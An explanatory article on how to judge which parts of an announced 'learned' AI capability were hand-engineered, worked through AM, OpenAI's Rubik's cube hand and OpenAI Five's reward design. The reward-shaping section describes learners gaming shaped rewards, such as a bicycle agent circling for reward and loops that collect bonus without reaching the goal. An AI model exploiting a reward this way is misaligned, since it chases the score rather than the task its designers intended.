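# Disclosing hand-engineered components when announcing learned AI capabilities

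## What counts as hand-engineered, and when it matters to a claim

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Laboratories regularly announce that a system has learned a task this way, such as playing a video game or turning an object in a robot hand. People or fixed code often do part of the work behind such a result. Engineers may have written rules for some decisions, narrowed the system's choices or attached an outside program, and specialists may have supplied hints. Disclosing hand-engineered components means saying in the announcement which of these were used and what they contributed.

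A component is learned if its behaviour comes from training, and hand-engineered if people specified its behaviour directly, in code, rules, prompts or advice. The headline claim is what a reader would understand the system can do from the title, abstract, blog post or press statement. Disputes arise when the headline claim credits training with something that a hand-engineered component did.

### The parts of a learned system

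Many well-known announcements concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a loop in which the learner, or agent, receives a representation of the state of its surroundings (an observation) at each step and selects an action from those available (the action space). One step later it receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the next action from the observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over the long run, which can mean passing up a small gain now. Many methods therefore also estimate the value of a state, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards.

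Designers choose the boundary between an agent and its environment. By the rule in Sutton and Barto's textbook, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent. Sutton and Barto ask students where to draw this boundary for driving. The actions could be movements of the steering wheel and brake, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. A program's makers could announce that it had learned to drive when it had learned only to choose destinations.

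Other systems learn from a fixed collection of examples, the training data. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) divides this process into the data, the set of rules the program could learn, the algorithm that searches that set, and the resulting rule. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from large amounts of text and then often by reinforcement.

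A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which many papers call a scaffold. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes this as the software that surrounds the model and acts on its replies. The harness assembles each request, runs the tools the model calls, records the conversation and handles failures. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. The first selects the instructions and history that the model sees, the second carries out the model's actions and prepares the next turn, and the third determines when the episode ends. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of model and harness, and the score measures the two together. This meaning of "agent" is much broader than in reinforcement learning, where the term excludes even a robot's own motors.

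### Where human design enters

Before training, people choose the data, the observations and the action space. Von Rueden and colleagues point out that ordinary machine learning already draws on human knowledge at this stage, mostly in preparing data and selecting useful features. Some researchers go further and build in equations, logical rules or simulation results. Hand-engineering is often the better way to build a system, because data may be scarce or the system may have to respect a law of physics or a safety regulation.

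During training, hand-engineering enters mainly through the reward. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and to keep their ideas about how to achieve it out of the reward. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Designers often add such intermediate rewards anyway, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives the learner little information about which actions helped. This practice, called reward shaping, builds the designers' view of which steps lead to the goal into the training.

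While the system runs, fixed rules may make some decisions in place of the learned policy (a scripted sub-policy), and outside software may do some of the calculation. With language models, most of this happens in the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that a harness with extensive support for a particular task may contribute part of the solution. But an awkward harness can also make a model perform below its ability. Outsiders have trouble telling which has happened because developers make most of these choices in code and, according to Joshi, rarely write them down.

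People also select what to publish. A group that runs a system a thousand times and shows the ten best outputs has added human judgement after the runs. The system may have produced those ten entirely on its own, but they don't show how often it produces anything as good, or whether it could have picked them out without help.

### A test for which design matters

Since every system contains human design, finding some in a particular system says little about whether its headline claim is sound. What matters is whether people or fixed code made the decisions for which the claim gives training the credit. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, put this as a condition, after examining a benchmark on which a script with no language model scored almost as well as leading models. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the set of decisions that a test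 claims to measure, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the harness actually leaves to the model. A claim about the model's capability is interpretable only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

The model must make every decision that the claim is about. It may make other decisions too, and fixed code may do any work that the claim does not cover. When a claim fails this condition, Zhang and colleagues allow developers either to give the missing decisions to the model and rerun the test, or to relabel the result as the performance of the whole system.

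The textbook's example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans shows how this works. The robot has separate components for interpreting its sensors, for navigating and for controlling its arm and gripper. Reinforcement learning governs only a high-level choice, which depends on whether the battery is high or low: search for a can, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. The designers removed recharging from the options when the battery is high, on the ground that it would always be foolish. Suppose that engineers wrote all the other components by hand, and that the company announces a robot that has learned to collect cans. An ownership map, a table that assigns each decision behind a result to the learned model, fixed code, outside software or a person, would look like this:

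| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Telling a can from other objects | Fixed code |
| Finding a way through the office | Fixed code |
| Moving the arm and closing the gripper | Fixed code |
| Not recharging when the battery is high | The designers, through the action space |
| Searching or waiting when the battery is high | Learned policy |
| Searching, waiting or recharging when the battery is low | Learned policy |

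Most readers would take the announcement to cover the first three rows, so the condition fails. The learned part is tiny. The robot has two options at high charge and three at low, so there are only six fixed policies, and an engineer could try them all in an afternoon. Under the first repair, the company would also train the robot to see, navigate and grip, which is far harder. Under the second, it would only need to write one sentence, "The robot collects cans, and it has learned when to search, wait and recharge."

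A research paper can make this kind of disclosure in a sentence or two. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, states that the model makes the task decisions. It defines "native capability" as the decisions the model makes through the supplied interfaces, including their helper functions, and specifies that the baseline harness adds no other perception or control modules. A reader who thinks the helper functions do too much of the work for the model can discount the result.

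Zhang and colleagues call ownership necessary but not sufficient for the claim, and add that the model's choices must vary and must affect the result. If $A$ is the action chosen and $Y$ the result, then $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ must exceed zero, and $E[Y \mid A=a_1]$ must differ from $E[Y \mid A=a_2]$ for some pair of actions. In an office where waiting brought in as many cans as searching, and searching used no battery, the robot would still own the choice between them, but the number of cans would not be evidence that it chose well. The score must also track whether the work is right, which a score for tidy paperwork does not do even if the model made every decision.

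The condition concerns decisions made while the system performs a task, so it must be extended to cover claims about learning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, how the system acquired the capability is irrelevant. Suppose the designers had given the can robot a bonus for every return to base on a low battery. The trained policy would still choose when to recharge, and the condition would hold for that choice. But it would be wrong to announce that the robot had discovered the value of recharging on its own, because the designers had built that value into the reward. For claims of that sort, $D_{\text{claimed}}$ has to include decisions from the training stage, such as which intermediate steps deserve a reward. This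 goes beyond the benchmark scores the condition was written for, but the logic is the same.

Deciding what the headline claim covers still takes judgement. "The robot collects cans" and "the robot learned to collect cans" sound similar, but only the second attributes the ability to training. Authors and critics can agree on which components were learned and which were hand-engineered, and still disagree about what an ordinary reader took the title to mean.

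### Three grades of disclosure

Hand-engineered components come up in three situations that call for different responses, but critics of an announcement often treat every such component as though somebody had concealed it.

If the headline claim mentions the hand-engineered component, the claim is narrower and nobody can fairly complain of being misled. A critic may still find the result less interesting than one achieved without the component, but that is a disagreement about the result's importance.

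Papers often mention a hand-engineered component only in the methods section or an appendix. A specialist can work out from there which parts were learned and which were hand-engineered, but someone who read only the press statement cannot. The paper is honest with specialists, but leaving the component out of the press statement is careless or worse. Rewriting the headline fixes this without changing the experiment.

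When the component is not disclosed anywhere, outsiders cannot work out $D_{\text{model}}$, so they cannot check the condition. They learn of the component only if someone inspects the code, fails to reproduce the result or gets an answer from the developers. Complete nondisclosure is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to establish. Reading the blog post and the main paper is not enough, because the component may be disclosed in the supplement or the released code.

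### An early case: AM

Complaints of this kind are older than modern machine learning. In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed a doctoral thesis on AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program that started from elementary set theory and built new concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM did not train on data, but like many learned systems, it was credited with finding things its author had not built in, in this case mathematics.

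The abstract of Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reported that the program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour, including the natural numbers and unique prime factorization. The same abstract disclosed that AM began with one hundred concepts and worked with 250 heuristics.

In his evaluation chapter, *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat reported that AM produced about two hundred new concepts, of which some 130 were acceptable and about two dozen significant. The reported discoveries all came from runs without user guidance, but a human had to work out the very best examples by hand. Lenat also wrote that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" what AM found. Removing one starting concept, equality, stopped the program from reaching numbers. This was an early ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component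 and measures the change. Lenat could not easily measure what each heuristic contributed, because many of them were intertwined in the code.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM to illustrate a wider problem in the field. They argued that researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating their theoretical content clearly, which left no stable base for further work. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Some of the published rules relied on terms that Lenat had never defined, such as two expressions being structurally similar. Lenat agreed with their general point. He maintained that he had described the control program accurately, but conceded that the rules needed more detail and that some of the obscure passages concerned AM's central method, writing and testing tiny Lisp programs.

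Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, later traced its most celebrated step in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). By his account, Lenat supplied a definition of when two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test of whether two lists have the same length. A heuristic then replaced every element of a list with the same token, so that lists of equal length became identical. AM used this heuristic only once, for this step. The result was a class of "bags of Ts", which Lenat named "Numbers". AM did construct something that behaves like the counting numbers, using a rule that Lenat wrote, but it was Lenat who recognised it as the concept of number. A claim that credits AM with that recognition fails the ownership condition.

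### What rests on such claims

Whether a component was learned or hand-engineered matters most obviously for forecasts, because the two kinds improve in different ways. More data and computing power can improve a learned component, while a hand-engineered one generally needs its experts again for each new task. Haase recalls that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM stalled for roughly this reason. By Lenat's own account, it ran out of powerful heuristics and had no means of making new ones.

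Other researchers choose their methods by what appears to have worked. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work built on AM's apparent breakthrough, and that its behaviour was difficult to replicate or extend. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich said AM succeeded as a display of novel behaviour but failed methodologically, because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. With fuller disclosure, researchers would still have needed those studies, but they would have known where to begin.

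Organisations also choose which models to deploy partly on benchmark scores, as Zhang and colleagues note, and evaluators use capability tests to judge whether a system could be misused or cause catastrophic harm. Regulators who credit a model with what its harness does will overrate the model alone, but if they test it without a harness, they may underrate what a user could do with both. The distinction also affects the costs investors should expect. Moving the can robot from an office to a hospital may require new training data if the robot learned to navigate, or a team of engineers if its navigation was hand-engineered.

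## How to take an announcement apart: the robot hand and the Rubik's cube

A reader can often check the ownership condition, that the model made the decisions for which it gets the credit, from what the laboratory has published. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the verb and the object of the headline claim, in the laboratory's own words.
2. List every decision between what the system receives and the outcome that the claim reports.
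3. Assign each decision to the learned model, fixed code, outside software or a person.
4. Mark when it entered: before training, during training, while the system ran, or when people chose what to publish.
5. Note where the laboratory says so, whether in the abstract, the blog post, the video or the body of the paper.
6. Restate the claim so that it credits training only with what was learned.

OpenAI's robot hand is a good worked example because the team published a detailed paper and outsiders then argued publicly over whether the announcement was misleading. Steps 2 to 5 produce an ownership map with two more columns than the one for the can-collecting robot.

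### The claim

In October 2019 OpenAI announced that a robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube. Its blog post, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), begins "We've trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts. In the launch tweet, reproduced in Boykis's *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (2019), OpenAI credited "an AI system" instead. Both statements use the verb "solve" with the puzzle as its object.

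"Solve" can mean working out which moves will restore a scrambled cube, or physically making those moves. Most people find the first part hard, so a newcomer would probably take the sentence to cover both, though the tweet later mentions dexterity, which favours the physical sense.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper, has a more careful abstract. It describes the task as one that "involves both control and state estimation problems". Control means moving the fingers, and state estimation means working out where the cube is and how far each face has turned. The abstract does not mention choosing the moves, or the program that chose them.

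### The decisions behind the result

That program was the Kociemba solver, standard software that involves no learning. According to Section 2.2 of the paper, it produces the sequence of steps for the hand to perform. Each step is a subgoal, either a flip that brings a different face to the top or a quarter turn of the top face. The designers chose this scheme because they found the top face far easier to turn than the others.

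The learned policy takes over once it has a subgoal. About twelve times a second, it selects one of 11 small movements for each of the hand's 20 powered joints. Each step therefore has $11^{20}$ possible actions, or roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$, which is more than the number of ways to scramble the cube.

The policy learned entirely in simulation, from the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice on randomly generated flips and turns. It received a reward for progress towards the current subgoal, 5 points for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The reward did not depend on whether the puzzle was closer to being solved, so training gave the policy no signal for learning to solve it.

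The team varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties of the simulation to help the policy work on a real hand. A method called automatic domain randomization widened the ranges whenever the policy performed well enough.

The policy also takes the state of the cube as input. A second neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Akkaya and colleagues obtained the face angles in two ways. In one, the vision network estimated them too, with some fixed code to keep track of them. In the other, the team used a Giiker cube, a commercial "smart" cube with Bluetooth, and rebuilt its internal sensors to measure each face angle to within about five degrees.

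| Decision | Who or what makes it | When it enters | Where OpenAI says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face to turn next | Outside software (the Kociemba solver) | While running | Blog post and paper |
| Splitting moves into flips and top-face turns | The designers | Before training | Paper; the blog post mentions both kinds of step |
| How to move the fingers | Learned policy | While running | Blog post and paper |
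| Where the cube is and how it is tilted | Learned vision network | While running | Blog post and paper |
| How far each face has turned | Sensors and fixed code in some experiments, the vision network and fixed code in others | While running | Paper; the blog post lists both cubes but does not say which one produced its success rates |
| Where the fingertips are | Outside motion-capture system | While running | Paper |
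| What earns a reward | The designers | During training | Paper |
| How the simulated hand and cube behave | The designers, then automatic randomization | Before and during training | Paper; the blog post covers the randomization |

### What the success rates measured

The blog post reports that the robot "solves the Rubik's Cube 60% of the time", and 20% of the time for a maximally difficult scramble. Both figures come from the same ten trials of the best policy, and in all ten the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it. Akkaya and colleagues explain that this is physically equivalent to solving a scrambled cube and leaves less room for human error in setting up. The substitution is fair as a test of dexterity, and the team also released an uncut video of the hand restoring a scrambled cube. But the Kociemba solver chose none of the moves in the ten trials. They came from a single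 random scramble, which the team generated with World Cube Association software and used every time.

The sequence required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 subgoals. It is described as "maximally difficult" because the hardest positions need 26 quarter turns. The hand completed the whole sequence in two of ten trials. It reached the halfway mark in six trials, which the team equates with solving a scramble that needs 15 turns. The 60% is therefore the share of attempts that reached the halfway mark of this sequence, not the result of a separate test on easier cubes.

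Both figures relied on the sensors inside the cube. When the same policy got the face angles from the vision network instead, it reached halfway in two trials and never finished. Its average fell from 26.8 subgoals to 12.8. The team had slightly modified even the cube used in these vision trials, cutting a corner off each centre sticker so that the network could tell each face's orientation.

Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten, and from about 3% to 56% for two in ten.

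The claim can now be restated: "We trained two neural networks in simulation, one to locate a Rubik's cube and one to flip it and turn its faces with a robot hand. Given a sequence of 26 turns, and with sensors in the cube measuring the angle of each face, the hand got halfway in six out of ten attempts and finished in two." An announcement of a full solve from a scrambled cube would also need to say that a standard program works out the moves.

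This is still a substantial result. A policy trained for two weeks with the team's older, manually chosen randomization averaged 1.8 subgoals on the same test. The best policy, which trained for months, could also perform several flips and turns with some of the hand's fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

### Which objections survive

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, posted a list of objections within days. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) summarized them: an existing algorithm had worked out the solution, the success rate was low, the team had not shown the skill on other objects, and it had modified both the hand and the cube. Marcus called the work impressive but mischaracterized, and suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement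 learning". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web.

Marcus's objection about the solver is valid for the headline. The opening sentence credits neural networks with solving the puzzle, but they did not choose the moves. The promotional video was worse. Irpan (2019), a robotics researcher's analysis of the project, quotes the video's narrator: "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube". That is true of the finger movements, but the video never mentions that a separate program had chosen the cube's moves. Irpan thought OpenAI was acting in good faith but had oversimplified and lost an important distinction.

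OpenAI did disclose the solver, however. The first sentence under "Our approach" in the blog post says the project used Kociemba's algorithm "for picking the solution steps", and a footnote repeats this. The paper states that its key problem is sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, a review that set out to separate progress from publicity, also understood both documents to say that the project was about manipulation.

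Defenders could add that the solver barely matters to the achievement. As Irpan points out, it makes none of the manipulation easier, and other researchers had already trained a program to solve the puzzle by reinforcement learning in 2018. OpenAI could probably have met the ownership condition for choosing moves by substituting a learned solver, but this would not have made the hand any more capable, and rewording the headline would have taken much less work.

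Press coverage gives some evidence of how ordinary readers understood "solve". The Washington Post's headline said the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own". The Post later issued a correction, which Marcus quotes in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), saying that the research concerned physical manipulation and not solving the puzzle. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot how to solve* (2019) reported that the hand had "figured out how to unscramble" the cube without human instructions. Science World's *Puzzle Solving Machine*, written for schoolchildren, credited the system's learned strategies with solving the puzzle in just 20 moves. Even Wiltz, in an article about this dispute, wrote that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube".

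Not every journalist made this mistake. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* didn't mention the solver, but it did describe the achievement as one of dexterity. Still, when several professional writers misread a claim in the same way, the wording is partly to blame.

The sensors received less attention than the solver, but they are the more serious problem. Irpan did not mind the solver, but objected to finding no mention in the blog post that the 60% had required a cube with sensors. The post does list that cube, among prototypes described as "stepping stones towards ultimately solving a regular Rubik's Cube". A footnote adds that the only modification was to the stickers. A careful reader would conclude that the success rates were for the regular cube, but the hand never completed the full sequence with that cube in ten trials.

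This objection holds whichever sense of "solve" the reader has in mind. The abstract lists state estimation as part of the task, and the blog post lists perception as one of the two problems the team focused on. But in the best trials, electronics inside the cube did part of that work. The abstract credits a "custom robot platform" alongside the training method, which partly defends the paper but not the blog post.

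When Marcus wrote that the success rate without sensors was zero for a fully scrambled cube, Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics work, replied "Not true Gary". The paper supports Marcus, though the zero comes from only ten trials, two of which got halfway. Zaremba had already acknowledged publicly that the results without sensors were weaker.

The low success rate is a fair criticism, but it has nothing to do with which parts were learned, and the blog post gave the 20% figure in its introduction. Whether the skill would extend to other objects is a question about the future. OpenAI presented the hand as a step towards general-purpose robots, but Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told MIT Technology Review that each new task had taken "a huge amount of engineering". *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported that OpenAI later disbanded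 its robotics team, but this doesn't settle Berenson's doubt, since a laboratory can drop a line of research for many reasons.

The map also shows a problem missing from Marcus's list as Wiltz reported it. OpenAI wrote that automatic randomization "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". Yet the team had added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand and calibrated its movements against the real one. Irpan notes that these changes raised performance from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. Randomization saved a lot of manual tuning, but the hand still depended on people building a good simulator.

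In a tweet that The Next Web reproduced, Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said he found the research interesting and liked demonstrations in general, but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" becoming the main way to spread research. The ownership map shows what people missed if they relied on the publicity, though not how a laboratory ought to publicise its work. OpenAI's tweet and video left out the solver, the blog post included it, and only the paper connected the sensors to the success rates. Liang and Kurenkov add that OpenAI tended to brief journalists before most other researchers had seen the work, so the first articles appeared before independent experts could correct them.

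### Mistakes in using the procedure

The most common mistake is to count ordinary engineering as concealment. OpenAI's team extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and set the motors' torque limits by hand, and the paper reports all of this. Readers wouldn't take the claim that neural networks learned to turn a cube to mean that the networks also built the hand. Marcus's complaint about the modified hand is therefore unjustified. He is right to complain about the modified cube, because its sensors did work that the announcement credited to perception.

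Another mistake is to draw one map of the components for a whole project instead of one for each result. OpenAI's experiments included one arrangement that used a Bluetooth cube and another that worked by vision alone. Much of the argument between Marcus and Zaremba came from treating the two as one system. It is safest to start with a particular number, such as the 60%, and find out which components were in use when the team measured it.

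The first step, finding the headline claim, has to use the laboratory's own text. A reader who takes the claim from a newspaper will hold the laboratory responsible for a journalist's wording, such as "on its own", which OpenAI did not write. Press reports are still useful as evidence of how people understood an announcement. The first step should also draw on more than one of the laboratory's documents, because someone who had seen only the video would suspect that OpenAI had hidden the solver, and someone who had read only the paper would not understand why the announcement was controversial.

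A correction can also go too far, as when The Next Web explained that an older program chose the moves and then wrote that the hand "just follows directions". An instruction to turn the top face clockwise does not specify how to move any of the twenty joints or what to do when the cube slips, so the policy had to learn both.

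## Checking rewards, allowed actions and scripted rules: OpenAI Five

In April 2019, six months before the robot hand, OpenAI announced that its system OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI Five learned by playing against copies of itself, but its designers also wrote a detailed reward, limited the actions it could take and left several decisions to fixed scripts. The scripts and limits can go into an ownership map as the cube solver did. The reward is harder to place because it influenced all of the policy's decisions through training but makes none itself during a game.

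### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is sparse if the learner receives it only when the task succeeds or fails, and dense if the learner also receives it for progress along the way. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper on OpenAI Five, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report that a typical game lasts 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps at which the policy picks an action. A sparse reward would give the learner a single signal for all of those steps.

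Delay makes this worse, because learning algorithms usually multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives. Berner and colleagues convert this factor into a time horizon, $H = T/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between actions. A reward $t$ seconds away then counts for about $e^{-t/H}$ of its value. With a horizon of three minutes, which the team used in many experiments, a win half an hour away counts for $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005% of its value. The team lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14 minutes over the ten months of training, but for much of that time the dense rewards had to provide most of the guidance.

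### Why one form of shaping leaves the goal unchanged

Dense rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures to the form of the extra reward and identified a form that avoids them. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, quotes one such failure from a 1998 experiment. Researchers rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

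Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions and a goal. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the final step into the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward short of the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. A learner that doesn't discount later rewards will get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

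The remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so a round trip has a total reward of -2, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

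The same cancellation happens on any route. If the learner passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and this is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$. Klassen also shows the effect on a single decision. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes this to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The amount subtracted does not depend on the action, so the best action stays the best.

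Setting the potential to zero at the end of the game matters when the game can finish in more than one way. If a loss had a higher potential than a win, for example, the shaping would give the learner a bonus for losing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives a final potential of zero as the only requirement on the potential when episodes have a finite length.

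*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such changes aren't always harmful. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), whose own rewards lack the guarantee, distinguishes two risks. A bonus at every step can favour delaying the end of the task. A single bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it may still change which route the learner prefers.

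The theorem concerns only the best possible policy, and real training usually stops short of that. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats it as a separate question whether the guarantee still holds under modern training techniques such as rescaling the rewards. Potential-based shaping can also contain a great deal of human knowledge. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the designer sets $\Phi(s)$ to the true value of each state, but a designer who can do that has practically solved the task already. A laboratory that reports potential-based shaping has given evidence that it kept the original goal, but it still needs to say how much help the learner had in reaching it.

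### The reward in OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability of beating professional players. In practice they maximised a reward with 21 entries, which they published in full:

| What the entry concerns | Events and amounts |
|---|---|
| Winning | 5 |
| Enemy buildings | Towers, from the outermost tier to the innermost: 2.25, 3, 4.5 and 2.25; shrine 2.25; barracks 6; the ancient's health 5; unlocking "mega" creeps (stronger computer-controlled soldiers) 4 |
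| Resources | Experience 0.002 per point; gold gained 0.006 per unit; gold spent 0.0006 per unit |
| The hero's condition | Health 2 and mana (magical energy) 0.75, each as a fraction of the maximum |
| Fighting | Dying −1; killing an enemy hero −0.6; killing a creep −0.16; killing a friendly creep to deny it to the enemy 0.15 |
| Special objects | Gaining the Aegis, which revives its holder, 5; losing the courier, which delivers items, −2 |
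| Position | −0.15 per second in the wrong lane |

The negative amounts for kills look strange, but kills also bring gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total.

Every reward except the one for winning shrinks during a game. Heroes become much stronger over time and collect rewards faster, so without a correction the late game would dominate training. The designers multiplied each of these rewards by $0.6^{m/10}$, where $m$ is the number of minutes played. At the start of a game a barracks is worth 6, more than the 5 for winning. At 30 minutes it is worth $6 \times 0.6^3 \approx 1.3$, about a quarter of a win. The agent receives two-thirds of this reward gradually as the building loses health and the rest when it is destroyed. The designers therefore set in advance how much a building was worth relative to a win, and how that changed during the game.

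OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. A parameter $\tau$, which OpenAI called "team spirit", set how much heroes on a team shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward was $\rho_i$ and its team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received $(1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training. The lower values early on gave each hero clearer feedback on its own actions.

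According to the paper, the team based the reward on "team members' familiarity with the game". They wrote it once at the start and made only minor changes when new versions of the game came out.

Berner and colleagues say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, but the reward for gold is enough to break the required form, because a hero keeps that reward even after spending or losing the gold. A hero that gains 100 gold early in a game, loses it and gains it back receives a reward of about 1.2, compared with 0.6 for gaining it once, though it ends up with the same amount of gold. The bicycle's round trip earned reward in the same way, although a hero that loses gold by dying is also penalised for the death.

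While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate, the real goal, rose.

The lane penalty is the most direct case of designers correcting a strategy. The heroes had learned to stay together as a group of five on one of the three lanes between the bases, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the other lanes. The team then randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes in training games and penalized it for leaving them. At the rate in the table, the penalty for half a minute in the wrong lane was almost as large as the reward for winning. The penalty showed little benefit in a later ablation, so it may have been unnecessary.

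Designers can also reward a particular tactic directly. In the June post that introduced the system, OpenAI (2018) gives the example of creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own side's creeps by getting in their way. An earlier program for one-against-one games learned this with a reward designed for it. Later, a team member left a two-against-two version training during a holiday, and it learned the tactic without such a reward, so only the later run supports a claim that a system found creep blocking by itself.

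### Decisions outside the learned policy

Four scripted sub-policies were still making decisions when OpenAI Five beat the champions:

- Ability builds: each hero improved its spells in a fixed order.
- Item purchases: a simple rule kept up a stock of consumable items, and each hero bought its other items in a fixed order.
- Item swaps: a rule of thumb kept roughly the most valuable items in the slots where a hero could use them.
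- Courier: a set of fixed rules controlled the unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

Items and abilities determine how powerful a hero becomes, so choosing them is a substantial decision. The choices also drew on human expertise. In its acknowledgements, the paper thanks Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for Dota "guides and builds". According to one appendix, the system trained without any human gameplay data, but according to a footnote in another, the random variations in training purchases drew on what people usually buy. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, relied on statistics from human games for comparable decisions.

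Another program chose the heroes. OpenAI Five had learned to estimate its chance of winning from the opening moments of a game, and the developers calculated this estimate for all 4.9 million possible matchups between two teams of heroes. A conventional, hand-engineered search algorithm then used these learned estimates to pick the hero that gave the best outcome, assuming the opponent made the strongest reply. The paper describes this program separately from the four scripts.

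The team also wrote filters that removed actions that were unavailable, for example because a spell was still recharging or no valid target was nearby. In the games against the champions, an average of about eight kinds of action remained at each step, out of a maximum of 30. Most of this filtering enforces the rules of the game, so it weakens the claim only a little. A filter that removed legal but foolish moves would weaken it more, as one did for the can-collecting robot that could not recharge on a full battery.

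The policy received about 16,000 processed values, such as the position and health of every visible unit, instead of pixels. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy, and rendering every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They took care to include only information that a human player could obtain, but the policy received all of it at once, while a person has to click through menus. They do not think this difference biased the comparison with human players much. Receiving this input leaves a claim about strategy mostly intact, but would undermine a claim that the policy learned to play from what a human sees.

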